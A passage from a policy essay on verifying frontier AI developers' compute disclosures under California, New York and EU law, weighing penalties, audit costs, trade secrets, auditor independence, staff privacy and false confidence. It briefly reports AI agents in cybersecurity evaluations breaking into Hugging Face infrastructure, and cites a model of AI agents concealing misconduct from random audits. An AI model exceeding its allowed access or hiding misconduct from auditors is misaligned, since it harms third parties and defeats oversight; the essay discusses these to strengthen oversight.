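California's authorities have much less to base an audit on. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), as enacted, requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own safety frameworks, but it doesn't ban false compute figures in general. Dean and Larsen suggest putting compute disclosures into the framework as a first step. A false statement about them could then become a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million according to an official California Legislature analysis.

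An earlier version of SB 53 included independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed them to address opposition, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the final law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Whistleblowers could be important for job records. If an engineer covered by the law saw a colleague delete entries in violation of it, the engineer could report this to the Attorney General, and the law bars the developer from retaliating.

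The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, is more favourable to the law. Its report *Trust but Verify* (2026) treats it as a first step towards generating evidence, but also concludes, like the others, that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating developers.

New York's law resembles California's but gives the regulator more discretion. Large developers must file a disclosure statement at least every two years. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the statement must contain all the information that a new office in the Department of Financial Services requires. The items the law lists concern ownership and contacts, so it is unclear whether the office could add compute figures. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the department's rulemaking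 and enforcement authority broad. MultiState notes that the regulator may consider extra reporting requirements, though the bill no longer requires third-party audits.

Neither state requires developers to keep their job records. Both laws require a developer that redacts a published document to keep the redacted information for five years, but that rule doesn't cover unpublished scheduler logs. A developer could routinely delete its logs, leaving none for a later investigator to request.

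It is unclear whether any of these authorities has examined a developer's job records. New York's law is not yet in force, so its authority cannot have examined any under it, and California's authority has no procedure for examining them. The Commission has been able to fine providers only since August 2026.

#### Whether penalties would deter cheating

In economic models of enforcement, rare inspections can deter violations if the penalty is large. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, find that rare random audits deter misconduct by AI agents if the agents can't learn in advance what the auditor will check and the evidence survives attempts to hide it. Both conditions make sense for companies too. But in their model the provider can set an agent's penalty as high as it likes, while the law limits the penalties a company can face.

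The caps on fines differ so much that the same audit could deter cheating in Europe but not in California. With a 95% chance of detection and California's $1 million penalty, a single violation has an expected cost of $950,000, while the 1.5 million GPU-hours that matter for Atlas 3 cost $3 million at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. The European maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million, so even a 10% chance of the full fine has an expected cost of €30 million.

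### Objections

#### Trade secrets

Job records would be valuable to a competitor. Script names, datasets and GPU counts show which ideas a developer is testing, and a sudden rise in one project's GPU-hours may reveal the developer's next model. Even a breakdown published every two weeks would reveal something about the developer's strategy.

Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. They suggest that a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or that an AI system summarise material no outsider may see. The published report can leave out the details. Lifland thinks public disclosure is desirable but less essential than verification, and auditors of one model could publish only whether its total compute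 passed a threshold. These measures protect documents better than they protect what auditors remember. An auditor who works for three competing developers will still know what the first one was doing, so rules would also have to limit whom auditors may work for next.

#### Cost

Reading AI companies' logs can be expensive. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into parts of the model-hosting company Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that in the investigation, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 just on using AI to read them, and had doubts about how reliable the AI's analysis was.

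An audit of job records would involve far less text because it would sample only a hundred or so jobs. If each job's code and logs came to 2 million tokens, 119 jobs would contain 238 million. METR's limit by the end of its investigation was 400 million tokens a minute. The staff time would probably cost more than the computing, but a few person-months cost little compared with a training run of over $100 million. Cost is a stronger objection for smaller developers and for continuous audits of every workload. Brundage and colleagues accept that costs rise with the level of assurance, which is a reason to save the most thorough audits for models near a threshold.

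#### Independence

A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop around, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also want alternatives to payment by the audited company. New York's law could be a model because it makes large developers share the costs of the new office, though it does not fund audits. If a regulator collected a similar levy and appointed the auditors, developers would not hire or pay them directly.

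An auditor can depend on a developer for tools as well as money. While METR was investigating an incident involving OpenAI's agents, it had to ask OpenAI several times to raise METR's token limits. During the review, an auditor of job records should bring its own tools or run an open model on machines the developer does not control.

#### Staff privacy

Job records show who was working at two in the morning and whose experiments keep failing. The sample database in Dean and Larsen's proposal lists usernames such as "mchen" and "rlopez" beside GPU-hours. Employees might reasonably fear that their managers would use such a database to rank them.

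Auditors rarely need staff names. If the job records identified staff by number, the auditor could still see that one person ran 40 similar jobs, and the developer could reveal a name only when the auditor wanted an interview. In a small team, colleagues could guess who was behind a number, so the developer should also limit who can search the database and for what purpose. Customers need protection too. Dean and Larsen would log transcripts of customers' conversations unless the customer has a no-retention agreement, but an auditor examining one model's training usually wouldn't need these transcripts and would need to know only whether the developer trained on any of them.

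#### False confidence

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* warns that audits can create false confidence or help a company look safer than it is. A compute audit carries this risk because its result looks precise. The public may read "9.8 × 10^25 FLOP, audited" as proof that the company ran nothing else, even if the auditor had only an exported list of jobs. In Gans and Holden's model, stronger auditing also leaves the remaining violations better hidden. If that holds for companies, an auditor can't treat a run of clean results as proof of honesty.

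Brundage and colleagues propose attaching the assurance level and assumptions to every conclusion, and withdrawing the conclusion when an assumption stops being true. For a compute audit, the report would state the counting rule, the clusters covered, the number of draws, the assumed q and the GPU-hours left unresolved. It would also need to state when its conclusion expires. For example, if the developer resumed training from the audited checkpoint, the old total would no longer describe the model.
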